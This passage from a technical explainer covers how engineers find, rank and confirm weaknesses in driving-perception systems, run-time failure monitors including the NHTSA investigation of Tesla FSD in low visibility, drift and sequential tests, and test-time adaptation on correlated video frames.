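In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to lengthen the list automatically. A language model suggests conditions that could cause errors, using general knowledge and captions of the images. These conditions can describe relations that separate tags miss, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, then scores each object from 0 to 1 on how well it fits the condition. The program keeps a condition only if errors become more common as the score rises. In their examples, it rejected "very distant cars" because the trend was inconsistent, and could not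 judge "cars occluded severely by trees" because there were too few such cars.

To test the method, three researchers defined 21 weak spots in the results of several object detectors, and annotators marked the matching errors. When the method picked the ten objects that best fitted each weak spot, an average of 73 per cent were correct, compared with 63 per cent for HiBug2, the best earlier method in the test. It also listed only 102 conditions, compared with HiBug2's 3,666. A language model judged that 74 per cent of the method's conditions related to a known weak spot, compared with 36 per cent of HiBug2's.

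These results probably overstate how well the method works. Zhang and colleagues removed every error outside the defined weak spots from the test, whereas real logs contain many other errors. The language model that judged the lists had also suggested the conditions for their own method. Conditions drawn from general knowledge alone scored 62 per cent, while those drawn from the images alone scored only 21 per cent. The method may therefore be better at listing familiar difficulties, such as occlusion, than at finding a weakness specific to one fleet or city.

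### Ranking groups by frequency and harm

The worst failure rate is not always the most urgent. A better starting point is the number of failures that a repair could prevent:

number of encounters × (failure rate under the condition − failure rate otherwise)

In the earlier example of low sun, the detector missed 160 of 400 pedestrians. At its usual rate of 3.5 per cent it would have missed 14, so low sun accounts for about 146 extra misses. A condition that occurs only ten times and has a failure rate of 90 per cent can account for at most nine extra misses. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) also considers both the error and the number of examples. It reports a slice only if the difference in error is large and statistically significant, and it gives priority to slices with few conditions and many examples.

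The number of encounters has to come from ordinary driving, because test sets often deliberately include extra examples of rare conditions, which would make those conditions look more common than they are.

Accounting for harm can reverse the order. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) counts a missed car as hazardous only if it is inside a region of interest in the image. Suppose one in 100 of the pedestrians missed in low sun was in the car's path, while all nine failures in the rarer condition were missed trailers standing across the lane. Low sun then accounts for about 1.5 dangerous misses and the trailers for nine, so the trailers should come first.

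### Weaknesses that appear by chance

A search that tests many groups will find some that look weak by chance. Suppose an engineer tests 200 groups in which the system fails no more often than elsewhere. At the 5 per cent level, each has a 1 in 20 chance of looking significantly worse, so about ten will appear to be weak spots. *Context-Aware Testing* (2024) gives the chance of at least one false alarm in *m* independent tests at level α as 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ, which is above 99.99 per cent for these 200 tests.

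Only nine yes-or-no attributes give 162 groups if the engineer tests every attribute and every pair. HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations. Even if all of them were harmless, testing each at the 5 per cent level would flag about 183 by chance.

The problem gets worse if the engineer treats frames as independent, because the calculated standard error is then too small. If the true standard error is twice the calculated one, about 41 of the 200 harmless groups will look weak. If it is ten times as large, as in the earlier example of 200-frame scenes, about 87 will. Biologists face the same problem with repeated measurements. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power* found that ignoring variation between clusters could raise the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to between 20 and 50 per cent.

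*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives an extreme example, with ten measurements on each of two rats. It compares the rats with a reference population using a p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if there is no real difference. Treating all 20 measurements as independent gave a p-value of 0.00000027, apparently overwhelming evidence of a difference. Treating the two rats as the independent units gave 0.287, which is almost no evidence. Ten encounters in fog on each of two mornings would pose the same problem.

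After choosing the right unit, the engineer still has to allow for running 200 tests. The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent level by 200, so a group is accepted only if its p-value is no more than 0.025 per cent. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to 5 per cent or less but, as *Context-Aware Testing* points out, a stricter test also misses more real weaknesses. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit, which is its rank divided by 200 and multiplied by, say, 10 per cent. It then finds the last p-value that is within its limit and accepts that group and every group ranked before it. If the tests are independent, no more than about 10 per cent of the accepted groups should be false alarms on average.

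The engineer can also search one part of the data for weak groups and test those groups on another part. *SubROC* (2025) does this and still corrects for the number of groups it tests in the second part. If ten of the 200 harmless groups pass the first test, a second test at the 5 per cent level on independent data should let through only about half a group on average.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) measured how well a two-part search works, using tests of a language model, in *Measurement Under Selection*. Their procedure, JANUS, shuffles each attribute's yes-or-no labels among the examples to create decoy attributes with no real link to the errors. An attribute moves to the second part only if its difference in error rate is large compared with those of the decoys. The second part must then show a difference of at least ten percentage points in the same direction.

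When the researchers shuffled the errors so that every pattern was false, the second part cut false reports considerably. In the audit with the most attributes, 41, JANUS selected at least one false pattern 23 per cent of the time and confirmed one 8.5 per cent of the time. The standard method, Benjamini–Hochberg, produced fewer false patterns than the decoys, with rates of 4.6 and 1.4 per cent. For driving data, either kind of shuffle would have to move whole scenes, because moving single frames would destroy the correlation that causes many of the false alarms.

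When samples are small, JANUS can fail to confirm a real weakness. With 80 examples in each part, it confirmed a real difference of ten percentage points in only 3.3 per cent of simulations. The difference had to reach about 36 points before JANUS confirmed it 80 per cent of the time. An engineer with few examples should therefore collect more before ruling out a potentially dangerous condition.

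### Confirming on fresh scenes

For the final check, the engineer writes down the condition and the definition of failure, then collects new encounters that meet the condition, whether or not the system failed in them. Choosing only suspicious encounters would repeat the mistake that misled the students in Johnson's study. People or a reliable second sensor must supply the correct answers, because checks for track gaps and broken rules would again miss objects the detector never finds.

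A small test can confirm a large weakness. Suppose the recordings suggest that a detector misses 40 per cent of pedestrians in low sun and 3.5 per cent otherwise. An engineer collects 30 new encounters in low sun, each from a different day and street. The detector would miss four or more about 2 per cent of the time if its true miss rate in low sun were only 3.5 per cent, and almost always if it were 40 per cent.

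The new failure rate is also the one to report, because the group was selected partly for its old rate, which is therefore probably too high. In the language-model tests by Repantis and colleagues, the attribute with the largest gap in error rate had a gap of 67 percentage points in the first part of the data and 48 in the second.

Recording in new places helps to identify the cause of a failure. If all the original failures in low sun came from one street, the cause might be a reflective shop window there. The engineer can test this by recording other streets in low sun and the same street at midday. If the detector fails only near the window, in any light, it does have a weakness, but "low sun" was the wrong description of it.

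Searching recordings can only find weaknesses under conditions that were recorded. If the system is supposed to handle snow but the fleet has never recorded any, snow will be missing from the list of weak spots even if the system fails in it. Engineers should therefore also compare the recorded conditions with the operational design domain and send cars out to record what is missing.

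## Monitoring during operation

Searching recordings takes days or weeks, but a car that drives into fog needs help within seconds. A run-time monitor estimates, during operation, whether the perception output is trustworthy. A monitor in the car should warn the car or its driver early enough to slow down or take over, using only a few seconds of unlabeled data. A monitor at the operator's office should show when the fleet is doing worse than it did last month, perhaps because of a software update or a new season. The operator can wait longer for this result and pay people to label some of the data.

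### Predicting failure from the camera image

A detector's own confidence is a poor basis for a warning, because the detector may produce no confidence score for an object it misses. Engineers can instead train a second network to predict failures from the sensor data alone, an approach called introspective perception that Rabiee and colleagues used to plan their robot's routes. This can work because recognizing that an image is hard is often easier than interpreting it. For example, a network can learn that washed-out images lead to bad distance estimates without being able to estimate the distances itself.

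In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) tried this on a small drone flying through a forest. The drone's software estimated distances from a single forward camera, and a planner chose among 78 five-metre paths. To collect training examples, the researchers added a stereo camera and treated its distance measurements as correct. For each image, they calculated the share of paths that the single-camera software had correctly marked as clear or blocked. They then trained a network on 50,000 images to score each image from 0 to 1, with higher scores where the software was likely to do badly. One half of the network processed a single image and the other processed the motion between several consecutive images.

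They tested the network on another 10,000 images, held out as continuous sequences rather than random frames. Discarding the images with the worst scores left smaller distance errors than discarding those for which the software's own uncertainty was highest. This was true for all three ways of estimating distance. For the least accurate of the three, selecting images by the software's own uncertainty was hardly better than chance.

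In flight, a score above 0.5 made the drone abandon its plan and move sideways, up or down without turning, for three seconds at a time, until the score fell. The researchers chose this manoeuvre because fast rotation and bad exposure were known to cause problems. The drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average before a pilot had to step in, or about 11 minutes at 1.5 metres a second, which was much farther than an earlier system. The monitor flagged overexposed images, fast turns and open ground, which it had not seen in training. But nobody had correct answers for these flights, so the numbers of false alarms and missed failures are unknown.

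A common alternative is to flag inputs that look unlike the training data. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* explains why this catches only some failures. A shadowed corner may resemble the training data and still be too dark to measure, and more training would not remove that uncertainty because it comes from the input itself. Another alternative is to run several networks and treat their disagreement as a sign of trouble, but computing time and memory grow in proportion to the number of networks. A failure predictor needs only one extra network and can learn from failures caused by unfamiliar inputs and by poor ones. However, it learns the failures of one particular version of the software, so engineers should retrain it, or at least retest it, after every update.

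### Reading the detector's internal activations

A neural network turns its input into an answer through many layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. A monitor can read these as well as the sensor data. *TRIM*, the monitor for missed objects mentioned earlier, does this for a lidar detector called CenterPoint, which it leaves unchanged. It works in three steps:

1. It reads the activations at up to three points inside the detector. At each point they form a stack of grids, called channels, and there are 640 channels in all.
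2. It reduces each channel to five numbers: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. A frame becomes a list of at most 3,200 numbers.
3. It passes the lists for the current frame and a few earlier ones to a small network, which gives the probability that the detector is missing something now.

The researchers trained and tested the monitor on nuScenes. They counted a frame as an error if the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. A detection counted only if it was within 3 metres of the object. They used 560 scenes for training, 140 for choosing settings and 150 for the final test. The test scenes contained 6,019 frames, of which 918 (about 15 per cent) were errors. The dataset has two labelled frames a second, so a four-frame window spans 1.5 seconds.

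The main measure was AUROC, the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen error frame a higher score than a randomly chosen good frame. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The table also shows the share of good frames that each monitor flagged when it was set to catch 95 per cent of the errors.

| Monitor | AUROC | Good frames flagged when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|
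| The detector's own confidence | 0.436 | 95.7% |
| Distance from similar training frames | 0.617 | 87.4% |
| Activation summaries, one frame | 0.686 | 81.8% |
| Activation summaries, four frames | 0.704 | 75.9% |

The detector's confidence did worse than guessing, probably because a crowded frame has more objects to miss and also more objects that the detector detects with high confidence. The best version of the monitor used only the two earlier reading points and left out the third, which is closest to the detector's output.

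Using four frames helped, but the monitor is still far from a usable alarm. At the 95 per cent setting, it would flag about 870 of the 918 error frames and about 3,870 of the 5,101 good ones. A flagged frame would have an 18 per cent chance of being an error, compared with 15 per cent for a frame picked at random. A higher threshold that catches only half the errors still flags 23.9 per cent of good frames and raises that chance to 27 per cent. *TRIM* recommends using the output alongside other evidence, not as an alarm on its own.

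The size of the AUROC gain from using four frames, 0.018, is also uncertain. The published margins cover three training runs with different random starts, but not the choice of scenes. AUROC fell from 0.736 on the scenes used for choosing settings to 0.704 on the test scenes, a drop nearly twice the size of the gain. The researchers attribute this drop to differences between the scenes. A paired resampling of whole scenes would show how certain the gain is. The results also come from one dataset and one detector.

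The researchers also tested whether the monitor could predict errors before they happened. With all three reading points, AUROC was 0.692 for the current frame, 0.697 for half a second ahead and 0.687 for 1.5 seconds ahead. The researchers acknowledge that persistent errors may explain part of this apparent foresight. If the detector is missing a cyclist now, it will probably still be missing the cyclist half a second later, so a monitor that recognizes the current miss also scores well on predicting the next one. The researchers plan a better test that counts only the start of each gap in detection.

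### Estimating accuracy over a sliding window

*TRIM* describes an earlier monitor that also combined frames. This 2021 system, by Rahman and colleagues, used a detector's internal features to estimate the detector's mAP over a sliding window of frames. Because it estimates accuracy while TRIM gives a yes-or-no warning, their published scores can't be ranked against each other.

An estimate of average accuracy is more useful to a fleet operator than to an individual car. If a detector processes 20 frames with ten objects in each, and misses only the pedestrian in the car's path every time, its recall is still 90 per cent. It would have the same recall if it missed only a distant parked car in each frame. But an operator who sees the estimate fall across the whole fleet for a week has good reason to investigate.

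A related weakness of a yes-or-no warning is that it doesn't identify the missed object. The car can slow down, but it can't steer around an object without knowing where it is. *TRIM* mentions another system, by Yang and colleagues, that predicts which objects a detector is likely to miss. If reliable, those predictions would be more useful to a planner than a yes-or-no warning.

### Tesla's low-visibility warnings

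The best-documented case of a monitor that may have failed on public roads involves Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance feature that requires the driver's full attention. In mid-2021 Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. At the same time it introduced a degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

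In March 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, upgraded its investigation of Tesla's FSD to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes this as the regulator's highest level of investigation and often the last step before a recall. NHTSA's opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes investigators reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

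The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began to develop an update to the detection system the next day. NHTSA's notice closing the earlier phase of the investigation includes Tesla's analysis that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. This does not mean the update would have prevented those three, and even if it had, the other six would have been unchanged. NHTSA's concerns cover both the original system and the updated one. In March the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it.

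Nine crashes can't give a failure rate for the monitor. The investigators found these cases because they ended in a crash, so the count leaves out cases in which a driver got a warning and took over. The number of failures is also uncertain. Tesla told the investigators that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. The agency was also examining six more recent incidents that might be related.

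In July the agency sent Tesla a letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), requesting most of what an outsider would need to evaluate the monitor. The agency asks for the number of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, the alarm thresholds, and the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust. It also asks how long the system takes to recognize an obstruction after it comes into view, and how long after that the driver gets an alert. Finally, it asks about changes Tesla made to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they led to more misses. Any monitor with an adjustable threshold has this trade-off between false alarms and misses, so a company under pressure from drivers who dislike false alarms may end up with a monitor that alerts them too late.

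The letter also mentions a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. These changes matter because detecting fog in time helps little if the driver doesn't notice the alert.

A monitor that relies on the cameras can still work when the cameras fail. The drone's monitor flagged overexposed images using the same kind of camera that the overexposure had impaired. It is probably harder to catch failures in which the image still looks usable but no longer shows the vehicle ahead. A second type of sensor could help in those cases, because an object that appears on radar but not in the camera's detections is a sign of trouble whatever the image looks like. NHTSA has asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", though a title is weak evidence of what the company's engineers had concluded.

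Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, took the opposite view of radar in a post quoted by Jalopnik, writing that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio. According to NHTSA, Tesla said in April 2025 that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Tesla has also argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers to be ready to intervene at all times, as Ott (2026) reported in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, an article about a separate FSD investigation. That argument is weaker for low visibility than for most failures, because a driver can see glare but not how much of the road the software can no longer detect. NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that conditions had impaired FSD. In its letter, NHTSA also asks Tesla whether a post by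 Musk, "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", is accurate.

Tesla's answers to NHTSA were due on 12 August 2026, but on 6 August the agency extended the deadline for some of them (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way.

### Harmful and harmless change

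An operator watching a whole fleet will always see the data change, and most changes do not matter. A drift test checks whether recent data differ from a reference sample by more than chance would explain. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares one measured quantity, such as image brightness. For every brightness level, it calculates the share of images in each sample that fall below that level, and its result is the largest gap between the two shares. Tests like this are easy to run because they need no labels, but they measure changes in the inputs rather than in the errors.

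In an invented example, a fleet's detector misses 1 per cent of vehicles on motorways and 3 per cent in towns, and the fleet splits its driving equally between the two. The average miss rate is 2 per cent. If the fleet moves to 80 per cent motorway driving, almost any drift test will detect the change, but the miss rate falls to 1.4 per cent.

A harmful change can be much harder to see in the inputs. In the earlier two-level model, the system fails in 60 per cent of encounters under one condition and 0.2 per cent otherwise. If that condition grows from 2 to 4 per cent of encounters, as low sun might in autumn, the overall failure rate rises from 1.4 to 2.6 per cent. But at most 2 per cent of the images have changed, so the largest gap in a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is no more than 2 percentage points. For a gap of that size to be significant at the 5 per cent level, each sample would need more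 than 9,000 independent scenes.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, therefore test the error rate itself. The operator first chooses a tolerance, the increase in error rate that would still be acceptable. The test raises an alarm when

lower bound on the error rate in use > upper bound on the error rate in testing + tolerance

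Suppose the test set gives an upper bound of 2.6 per cent on the error rate, and the tolerance is 1 percentage point. The alarm then sounds once the data show that the error rate in use is above 3.6 per cent. The move to motorway driving would not set it off, however much the images changed.

The drawback is that the operator needs correct labels for data from the road. People can label a random sample of encounters each day, but if labelling takes three days, every alarm comes at least three days late. Signs of error that need no labels, such as the broken tracks used to search recordings, are faster, but they are safe to use only if their relation to real errors stays the same. A detector that begins to miss objects completely may produce fewer broken tracks even though it is doing worse.

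### Tests that an operator can check at any time

Most statistical tests are designed for a single check of a fixed amount of data, but an operator checks every hour or every day. If a single check has a 0.13 per cent chance of a false alarm, 1,000 independent checks have a 74 per cent chance of at least one. A sequential test keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often the operator checks.

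One way to build such a test is to treat it as a series of bets. Suppose the acceptable failure rate is 2 per cent of encounters, and the operator wants to know if it has risen to about 10 per cent. The test starts with an imaginary capital of 1. After each failure it multiplies the capital by 0.10/0.02 = 5, and after each success by 0.90/0.98 ≈ 0.918. If the true failure rate is 2 per cent, the capital doesn't grow on average, because

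0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.918 ≈ 1

Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the capital ever reaches 100 to 1 per cent. The operator can check the capital after every encounter and raise the alarm as soon as it reaches 100. Three failures in the first three encounters would trigger the alarm, since 5³ = 125. If the failure rate is 10 per cent from the start, the alarm comes after roughly 60 encounters on average.

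Podkopaev and Ramdas use bounds with the same property. Their bounds form a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that the test updates with each new example. With, say, 95 per cent probability, every interval in the series contains the true value. For an ordinary 95 per cent interval, the guarantee holds only for a single check.

A long run without failures makes the betting test slow to detect a later rise in the failure rate. After 100 successes in a row, the capital is down to about 0.0002, and if the failure rate then jumps to 10 per cent, the test needs more than 150 further encounters on average to reach 100. The usual remedy, called CUSUM (cumulative sum), is to reset the capital to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The test then no longer limits the chance of ever having a false alarm, but the average number of encounters between false alarms is at least as large as the threshold.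 With a threshold of 10,000, the test detects a jump to 10 per cent after a little over 100 encounters.

Both versions require the chance of failure at the next step to be no more than 2 per cent, whatever has happened so far, and video rarely meets this requirement. If the operator feeds in frames, a single missed school bus sets off the alarm after three frames. Feeding in encounters works better, but failures can cluster across encounters too. In the two-level model, the average failure rate of 1.4 per cent is within the limit, but after one failure the chance of another under the same condition is 52 per cent. The next encounter would then triple the capital on average, although nothing about the fleet has changed. The operator can largely avoid this by drawing encounters at random from the whole fleet, with no more than one from any place and day.

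### Why an ordinary drive looks like a change

Conformal test martingales are another family of sequential tests, and they need neither labels nor a target failure rate. They test whether the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same examples is equally likely. Independent draws from a fixed distribution are exchangeable. The test scores each new example for strangeness, such as by its distance from the training images, and ranks it among all the examples so far. The example's p-value is the share of examples, including itself, that are at least as strange. If the data are exchangeable, the new example is equally likely to have any rank, so small p-values are rare. After each example, the test multiplies its capital by a factor such as 0.5/√*p*, which is a bet that small p-values will be common.

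A car records 300 frames on a sunny road and then enters a tunnel. The strangeness score measures darkness, and every tunnel frame is darker than every frame before the tunnel. The first tunnel frame has a p-value of 1/301, which multiplies the test's capital by 8.7. The second has a p-value of at most 2/302, and the third of at most 3/303. If the test resets its capital to 1 whenever it falls below 1, the capital passes an alarm threshold of 100 by the third tunnel frame. Raising the threshold to 10,000 delays the alarm to the sixth tunnel frame at the latest, which is 0.6 seconds after the car enters the tunnel at ten frames a second.

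The alarm is correct in that the frames are not exchangeable. But the car may drive through that tunnel every day, the training data may include it in the right proportion, and the detector may work well inside it. The test would probably raise no alarm if the same frames were shuffled, because it has detected temporal correlation, which is present in every ordinary stream. To detect distribution shift with this kind of test, an operator should give it one score per scene, from scenes drawn at random across the fleet.

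### False alarms when frames resemble each other

Correlation also causes problems for simpler alarms. Suppose an operator receives five random scenes from the fleet every hour, each lasting 20 seconds and containing 200 frames. The operator averages a monitor's score over all 1,000 frames and compares the result with its long-run average. If the score of a single frame has a standard deviation of σ, and the frames are independent, the average has a standard error of σ/√1000. A three-sigma alarm sounds when the average is more than three standard errors, or about 0.095σ, above normal. In a stable fleet this happens in 0.13 per cent of checks, about once a month.

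But frames within a scene are alike. If the within-scene correlation is about 0.25, the effective sample size is only 20. The true standard error is σ/√20, about seven times as large as the operator assumed. The alarm limit is therefore only 3/√50 ≈ 0.42 true standard errors above normal, and the average exceeds it by chance in about 34 per cent of checks. The operator gets about eight false alarms a day instead of one a month, and will probably soon stop looking at them.

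### What each remedy costs

The quickest remedy is to calculate the limit from the true standard error, which raises it from 0.095σ to 0.67σ above normal. False alarms return to 0.13 per cent of checks, and the operator still gets a result every hour. But a change must now be about seven times as large to trigger the alarm, so a moderate decline could continue undetected for months.

To keep the original limit of 0.095σ and still have few false alarms, the operator needs the equivalent of 1,000 independent frames. That takes 250 scenes, or 50 hours at five scenes an hour. Longer clips of the same scenes would add almost nothing. A long window also dilutes short problems. If the detector fails badly for one hour of fog, that hour makes up only a fiftieth of the average. Some operators may want two alarms, one with a short window and a wide limit for sudden failures, and one with a long window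 and a narrow limit for slow decline. They would need to set the limits so that the two alarms together do not cause too many false alarms.

The operator can shorten the wait by comparing each scene with the usual score for similar conditions, rather than with the overall average. Much of the difference between scenes comes from conditions the operator can record, such as fog, darkness or the type of road. If the recorded conditions explain 80 per cent of the variance between scenes, 53 scenes are enough for the original limit, and the wait falls from 50 hours to about 11. This method needs good reference data for each condition. It also hides any harm from a change in the mix of conditions. If fog becomes twice as common, every foggy scene can look normal for fog while the fleet's failure rate rises, so the operator should also track how common each condition is.

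A separate alarm for each condition would show which condition has a problem, but it would be slow to detect problems in rare ones. If fog occurs in 2 per cent of scenes, collecting 53 foggy scenes requires about 2,650 scenes in total, which takes 22 days.

Counting failed encounters gives a measure closer to safety than an average score does. Suppose each scene has one encounter, which people label as a success or a failure, and the normal failure rate is 2 per cent. The operator waits for 100 encounters and raises an alarm if eight or more are failures. If the failure rate is still 2 per cent, about 0.09 per cent of checks raise a false alarm. If it has risen to 10 per cent, a single check has a 79 per cent chance of detecting the rise. At five encounters an hour, each check takes 20 hours of operation, plus the time for labelling.

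| Method | Scenes needed | Wait at five scenes an hour | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original alarm | 5 | 1 hour | A false alarm in 34% of checks |
| Wider limit | 5 | 1 hour | Detects only changes about seven times as large |
| Longer window | 250 | 50 hours | Dilutes short problems |
| Like conditions, all scenes together | 53 | 11 hours | Needs reference data and can hide a change in the mix |
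| Like conditions, fog only | 2,650, of which 53 foggy | 22 days | Slow for rare conditions |
| Counting encounters | 100 | 20 hours plus labelling | Needs correct answers |

Processing more scenes per hour would shorten the waits. At 500 scenes an hour, an operator would fill the 250-scene window in half an hour, but those scenes would all share the same weather. To average over weather, the operator has to wait for it to change or draw scenes from cities far apart. For a rare type of encounter, the size of the fleet matters most. If each car meets a stopped school bus once every ten days, a fleet of 1,000 cars collects 100 such encounters in a day, while a single car would need almost three years to collect as many.

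## Letting the model adapt to the stream

A monitor can detect that perception has become unreliable, but it can't improve it. Test-time adaptation tries to do so by updating the model during use on the unlabelled data it receives. If a car drives into fog, for example, its network could adjust to foggy images within a minute or so. Adaptation works well on shuffled images, but on correlated frames, common methods often make the network much worse than leaving it unchanged.

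### Two ways to adapt

Most methods act on batch normalization, a step that many networks apply after each layer. A feature *f* is one of the intermediate numbers that the network calculates from an image. Batch normalization rescales it:

*f′* = γ(*f* − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learned in training. In ordinary use, μ and σ stay fixed at their training values.

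The simplest form of adaptation recalculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ from recent inputs, usually a batch of about 64 images. Suppose a feature averages −1 for cars and +1 for pedestrians, and fog adds 3 to both. A batch with equal numbers of each has a mean of 3, and subtracting that mean returns cars to −1 and pedestrians to +1.

The other form also changes some of the network's weights, so that its predictions become more confident. Tent, a widely used method from 2021, adjusts γ and β after each batch to reduce the entropy of the predictions, which is

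*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, summed over the classes,

where *p* is the probability that the network gives to a class. A prediction of 60 per cent car and 40 per cent pedestrian has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90 and 10 per cent has 0.33. The method relies on the network's first guess being right more often than not.

In *NOTE*, Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022) tested both forms on CIFAR10-C, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, altered with 15 kinds of artificial distortion such as fog, noise and blur. Without adaptation, their network misclassified 42.3 per cent of the images. On shuffled images, recalculating the statistics cut this to 21.6 per cent, and Tent cut it to 18.8 per cent. When the same images were reordered so that each class came in bunches, the error rate was 73.4 per cent with recalculated statistics and 76.4 per cent with Tent.

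### Why correlated input breaks both

In clear weather, the feature from the earlier example averages −1 for cars and +1 for pedestrians. If the vehicle is waiting at a crossing and all 64 images in the batch show pedestrians, the batch mean is +1, and subtracting it moves the pedestrians' average to 0. A batch of only cars also ends up averaging 0, so later layers can no longer use this feature to tell the two apart. The method cannot distinguish a shift in the mean caused by weather from one caused by a street full of pedestrians.

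Dividing by σ makes the damage worse. If pedestrians vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.2, σ is about 1.02 in a mixed batch but 0.2 in a batch of pedestrians. The division therefore makes chance differences between pedestrians about five times as large in the pedestrian batch as in the mixed one.

Updating the weights does damage more slowly. Suppose the network gives a pedestrian a 60 per cent chance of being a car. Reducing the entropy pushes that figure up, perhaps to 65 per cent. The next frame shows the same pedestrian in the same light, so the next update pushes it up again. In a shuffled stream, images of other things would pull the weights in other directions, but here nothing does. Because the network applies the same γ and β to every input, the change also affects how it classifies everything else.

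Yuan and colleagues recorded this decline on CIFAR100-C, a similar benchmark with 100 classes. They ran the network through the 15 distortions one after another, with images of the same class grouped together. Without adaptation, the network's average error rate was 46.4 per cent. Tent's error rate was 53.3 per cent on the first distortion, 77.6 on the second, 93.0 on the third and 98.3 on the last, close to the 99 per cent expected from random guessing. Recalculating the statistics without updating any weights gave error rates between 45 and 59 per cent throughout. The harm from skewed statistics therefore appeared at once and grew little, while the errors from the weight updates accumulated.

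Real driving order has the same effect. Gong and colleagues classified objects in KITTI driving frames to which other researchers had added artificial rain. The network's error rate was 12.3 per cent without adaptation, 35.4 per cent with recalculated statistics and 39.6 per cent with Tent.

### Four remedies

Gong and colleagues' own method, NOTE, changes both steps. It calculates each feature's mean and variance within a single image and compares them with the values stored from training. If the difference is less than four standard errors, and so could be due to chance, NOTE keeps the stored values. Otherwise it corrects them only by the amount above that threshold. NOTE doesn't use the other images in the batch for this, so a run of pedestrians can't skew the result.

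NOTE updates the network's weights using a memory of 64 images. It tries to balance the classes in this memory, using the network's predictions as labels. When the memory is full, an image from a less common class replaces one from the most common class. If 200 pedestrians arrive in a row, the cars already in the memory stay there.

On CIFAR10-C, the selective normalization alone reduced the error rate from 42.3 to 24.6 per cent, and adding the memory and the weight updates reduced it to 21.1. The normalization alone is useful for an engineer who wants to keep the weights frozen, since the same image always gives the same output. But Gong and colleagues built it into their network before training, so it doesn't suit a car whose network is already trained.

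RoTTA, Yuan and colleagues' method, also keeps a class-balanced memory, but it discards old and uncertain images first because conditions may have changed since they arrived. It takes its normalization statistics from a slow moving average over the memory. It also runs two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The student trains on heavily altered versions of the stored images to match the teacher's output for lightly altered versions. After each update, the teacher's weights move 0.1 per cent of the way towards the student's. The teacher makes the predictions, so a few bad batches barely affect them. Replacing the student-teacher training with plain entropy reduction, while keeping everything else, raised the error rate on CIFAR100-C from 35.0 to 95.0 per cent. Removing the balanced memory instead raised it only to 46.3 per cent.

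*Un-Mixing Test-Time Normalization Statistics* (Tomar, Vray and colleagues, 2024) presents UnMix-TNS, a method that avoids storing images, which helps where privacy rules forbid it. It keeps several sets of statistics, 16 in the paper's timing test. Each new image mostly updates the sets it resembles, and the network normalizes with an average over all of them. In the example, one set might stay near −1 and another near +1, so their average would remain near 0 even if only pedestrians appeared. The method would probably do worse if the weather changed during such a run, because the set for cars would be out of date until some cars appeared.

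Wang, Chi and colleagues, in *Distribution Alignment for Fully Test-Time Adaptation with Dynamic Online Data Streams*, keep the training data as a fixed target. Before deployment, they record the average mean *m* and variance *d*² of each feature on the training data. During use, they adjust γ and β to reduce the gap

(1/*C*) Σ ( |*m*(use) − *m*(training)| + |*d*²(use) − *d*²(training)| ), summed over *C* features,

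together with the entropy of confident predictions. A batch of pedestrians would still push β the wrong way in the example, but only by a small step, and a later batch of cars would push it back. A very long run of pedestrians could still do harm.

The table gives each method's error rate on streams where classes arrive in bunches, followed in brackets by the unadapted model's rate from the same study. ImageNet-C is a harder benchmark, with 1,000 classes.

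| Method | CIFAR10-C | CIFAR100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOTE | 21.1% (42.3%) | 47.0% (66.6%) | 80.6% (86.1%) |
| RoTTA | 25.2% (43.5%) | 35.0% (46.4%) | not tested |
| UnMix-TNS | 26.8% (43.5%) | 39.2% (46.5%) | 70.4% (82.0%) |
| Alignment | 24.3% (43.5%) | 31.6% (46.5%) | 64.8% (82.0%) |

All four methods beat the unadapted network in their inventors' tests, but the table does not rank them fairly. NOTE started from a weaker network. The figures for RoTTA and UnMix-TNS come from running through all 15 distortions without a reset, whereas Wang and colleagues reset their method for each one. When they ran it through all 15 on ImageNet-C without resetting it, its error rate was 68.6 per cent.

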